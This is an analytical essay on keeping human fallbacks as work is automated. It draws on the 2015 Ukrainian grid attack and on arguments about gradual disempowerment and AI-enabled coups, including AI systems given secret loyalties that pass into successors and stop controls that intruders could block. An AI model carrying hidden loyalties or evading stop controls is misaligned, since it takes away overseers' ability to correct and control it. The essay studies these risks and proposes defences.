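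The hackers struck all three companies within half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power. They also tried to make recovery difficult. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, the hackers wiped computers and permanently disabled devices that carried commands to the substations. Thousands of fake calls jammed one company's phone lines, so customers couldn't report outages. In the early evening, the hackers cut the backup power to a control centre, and its staff could no longer see what was happening on their network.

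Crews still restored the power within six hours. The substations had kept their Soviet-era manual controls, so people could drive out and switch the electricity back on by hand (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2016).

The old controls would have been useless without enough people to reach them. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for about three hours. As a hypothetical example, if a crew takes an hour to reach a substation, check it and reconnect it, ten crews can restore all 30 in three hours, while two crews would need 15 hours. A company that had kept only enough staff for routine repairs would likewise have taken longer to restore power. The Ukrainian crews probably also had a lot of practice, since power cuts were common in the area.

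The worst-hit companies then ran their networks by hand for months because they couldn't trust their computers. Manual operation can take far more people than one night of repairs. Keeping one person at each of 30 substations around the clock would require 126 people working 40 hours a week.

Automation made the attack possible, since the hackers could open so many circuit breakers only because the companies had connected them to remote controls. The companies recovered because they had kept the manual handles and the crews when they automated. They were also lucky that the day was unusually warm for December and that hospitals had their own generators. Most importantly, the hackers opened breakers, which a person can close again. If they had destroyed large transformers, the crews could not have restored power by closing breakers.

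American utilities might find such a recovery harder. E&E News reports that Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, said the industry "could be run manually" because it used to be. But Marty Edwards, who led the federal team for attacks on industrial control systems, said this is easier for a company with people to send out. In BRINK News' *Utilities Cybersecurity*, the consultant Frances Cleveland doubts that companies in industrialised countries have enough experienced staff for the kind of repairs that saved the Ukrainian system.

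US utilities have started to prepare for running the grid without its digital systems. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes their plans, which include keeping switches that a person can turn by hand. Archer's *Retro Ideas for the Smart Grid Spark Controversy* describes a bill to study manual and analogue controls, which Congress passed in 2019 as part of a defence act.

Former employees can sometimes supply skills that current staff lack. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants switched to manual operation, and retired workers who remembered the old paper routines came back to help. A plant that has run automatically for forty years will have no former workers who know how to run it manually.

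### When institutions no longer need people

Utilities employ line crews for everyday work, and their customers get a manual fallback as a by-product. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that human work also gives institutions a reason to serve people, a much larger by-product.

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices, fight its wars and mostly obey its laws. Even a selfish ruler therefore has reasons to build schools and clinics and to avoid provoking a revolt. Companies need workers and customers. If AI did the work and produced the revenue, these reasons would weaken, and institutions might slowly stop serving people without anyone deciding that they should.

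Competition would be enough to drive this process, even if no AI plotted against humanity. A company that kept slow human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that held back might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Companies with large profits from AI could lobby for friendlier laws, while AI-written news and entertainment could change what voters want. People would still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would have less and less effect on what happened.

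Governments might have less incentive to protect jobs if they relied less on taxing workers. The US federal government gets about half its revenue from personal income tax and about a third from payroll taxes, so mass unemployment would severely strain its budget. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax instead, officials could worry more about a power cut at those companies' data centres than about a million people out of work.

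The closest comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, perhaps partly because rulers with oil money don't have to bargain with taxpayers. But in a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make countries less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Oil money may do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to turn democracies into autocracies. That would be a more hopeful precedent, and weaker support for Kulveit's argument.

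Taxing AI to pay everyone an income could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state to keep paying. Alaska offers a small-scale example. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Most Alaskans could cope with the cut because they had other income, which people living entirely on such a payment would lack.

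### Orders that people refuse

A president who wants to rule illegally needs soldiers to surround parliament, police to arrest its members and officials to keep the government running. Some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing these people with AI would remove their power to refuse.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly make military and government AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might then build into their successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

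The more people a coup depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. If machines replace all but three of them, the chance that those three all obey is about 73%. Real commanders don't decide independently, because each wants to know what the others will do. One public refusal may encourage others, but a coup that already seems to be winning may persuade doubters to join.

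History has examples of both. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to hand over money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The head of the special forces was ordered to drag out its members and later testified that he had not done so. Within three hours of the declaration, parliament voted to end martial law.

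In Beijing in 1989, by contrast, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced Xu, who later went to prison, and other officers led the troops into the city. One refusal achieves little if the government can quickly find someone else who will obey.

There is also a case for replacing soldiers, who carry out most coups. A machine that reliably rejected unlawful orders would be safer than a frightened 19-year-old who didn't know what the constitution allowed. But its safety would depend mainly on who could change its instructions. A government that wants its army to follow unlawful orders has to persuade, threaten or replace thousands of people, which takes time and is hard to hide. A few people with the right passwords might be able to reprogram a robot army overnight.

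Refusal can also do harm. In 2015, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences because the Supreme Court had given same-sex couples the right to marry. Officials who can block a tyrant can also block a court or an elected government, and automating their work would remove both kinds of refusal.

### Do rights depend on usefulness?

Rulers and employers have often oppressed people whose work they needed. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and used violence to keep them there. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, wages rose in England and serfdom gradually disappeared. But in much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually responded to scarce labour by tying peasants more tightly to the land. Needing people's work gives a ruler a reason to keep them working, which can mean paying them better or preventing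 them from leaving.

People who don't work can also have secure rights. Since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, except briefly after the pandemic. Pensioners get this treatment largely because so many of them vote. This only partly tests Kulveit's argument, because no country has yet had an electorate whose work hardly anyone needed, and pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves.

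Davidson makes a related objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own companies and land, hold the formal positions of power, and be able to tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence, but expects it to pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. It is hard to see why this group would let itself lose power too if its AI systems followed instructions and warned it of the danger. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals.

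One could reply that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. British kings noticed they were losing that power, though, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. For most people, the disagreement makes little practical difference, since someone without shares or political office would lose influence in either future. Ownership also protects people only while courts and police enforce it, so that protection depends on whom the police obey.

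In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the mechanism, arguing that gradual scenarios include only the processes that make matters worse and treat people as onlookers. He says people who lose their jobs or freedom organise, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ, so the European Union might cushion job losses while the United States did not. Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and sudden breaks instead of a smooth decline, though he accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

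The criticism is strongest for the near future. Hollywood writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, because the studios still needed scripts from them. Once an employer can do without its workers, a strike gives them no leverage. They could still resist through elections and protests, but whether protests succeed depends partly on whether the police are willing to attack a crowd. The Luddites' revolt failed after the government sent in thousands of troops. Jedlička's argument is therefore a good reason to expect workers to resist, and to expect them to have a better chance of succeeding while others still depend on them.

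Two other works narrow the claim. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can delegate a great deal without losing power, as long as they keep the right to decide, a substitute for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The Ukrainian companies could abandon their control software for months because they had a substitute for it.

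Together, the historical cases suggest that the need for people's work gives them bargaining power if they can already organise, but does not create rights by itself. If their work were no longer needed, elections, courts and property law would have to protect people without the support of that bargaining power, and nobody knows how well that would work.

### Remedies and their costs

Publishing intervention rates would be the easiest remedy, since companies already collect most of the data. Outsiders could then see people leaving a process before they had all gone. But a company could improve its figure by telling staff to step in less often, which could make the machine more dangerous. Regulators would therefore also need to publish the consequences, such as blocked ambulances or wrong decisions. Publishing these figures still wouldn't give anyone the power to stop anything.

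Minimum staffing keeps people on site but is expensive. Watching 30 substations around the clock would take 126 people, who would cost about $10 million a year at a hypothetical $80,000 each. If the company had 100,000 customers, each would pay about $100 more a year, mostly for people to watch equipment that was working normally.

Keeping people in the loop can also lead to more deaths. More than 35,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars caused half as many deaths per mile, a rule that kept people at the wheel everywhere would lead to over 17,000 additional deaths a year. The rule would preserve very little control over AI or government, since a commuter has no special knowledge to reveal and no important order to refuse. Davidson goes further and says it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand decisions to AI that was competent and had the right aims. That is hard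 to dispute if the AI meets those conditions, but people would first need a reliable way to check that it does.

A staffing rule therefore makes most sense when it keeps people who have an important power that nothing else provides equally well. The case for one is stronger for soldiers and election officials than for taxi drivers. A rule that only sets a number of jobs may preserve some of these powers and lose others. For example, the maintenance workers on New Jersey's semi-automated cranes can repair a crane, notice a danger and go on strike, but they may not know how to load a ship.

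Keeping crews practised in manual operation is much cheaper than permanent staffing because they can do other work between drills. If 30 people each practised six days a year, the total would be 180 working days, less than one full-time job. The company would also have to maintain the old handles, paper maps and radios, and employ enough people nearby. Drills carry some danger, since a mistake can cut off customers or injure a worker. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access quickly and keeping spare parts for equipment that an attacker might destroy. They also advise varying the exercises, because a company that planned only for the previous attack might still fail.

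Some services cannot realistically be run by hand. People could not trade shares at the speed of today's markets, or check each of the billion actions that Anthropic's software screens in a month. For these services, the fallback has to be a simpler version, a second automated system or a safe shutdown.

A shutdown needs a stop control that doesn't depend on the system it is meant to stop. If the button only sends a request to the same software, a fault or an intruder can block it. The control needs separate wiring, separate power and someone with the authority to use it. But attackers can use stop controls too. The Ukrainian hackers caused the blackout by using the companies' own switches, so making a switch easier to reach can also make an attack easier. SANS and E-ISAC suggest limiting each workstation to one part of the network, so that an intruder who takes over one screen can't shut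 down everything. For the most dangerous controls, a company could require someone to be physically present, which would keep out remote hackers but slow the response in an emergency.

Legal duties built into automated state functions would be meant to replace officials who can refuse. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen without such duties. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their yearly tax records and demanded money with much less human checking than before. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The software would spread that income over all 26 fortnights and treat the person as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed.

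The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people in this way. Some employees saw the problem and complained to their managers, without success. The scheme collapsed in 2019 after people pursued for debts sued the government. The staff who objected had no power to stop the letters, so keeping more staff would not have been enough. A rule in the software that blocked any demand without proof of what the person earned in each fortnight could have stopped the letters. With that rule, the government would also have recovered less money from people who did owe it, or needed more staff to find the proof.

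Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose similar limits on a larger scale. Government and military AI should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, outside experts should search it for secret loyalties, and no single person should control all of it. But laws are often vague, so a cautious system might refuse a lawful order in the middle of an invasion. If officials can override the refusal, a would-be dictator would first need to gain control of the override.

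One way to reduce that danger is to require approval from several institutions that don't answer to each other, such as a court, a parliamentary committee and the military, before anyone can change what the system will refuse to do. This would be slow, and it would work only if the people asked to approve a change understood it and were free to say no.
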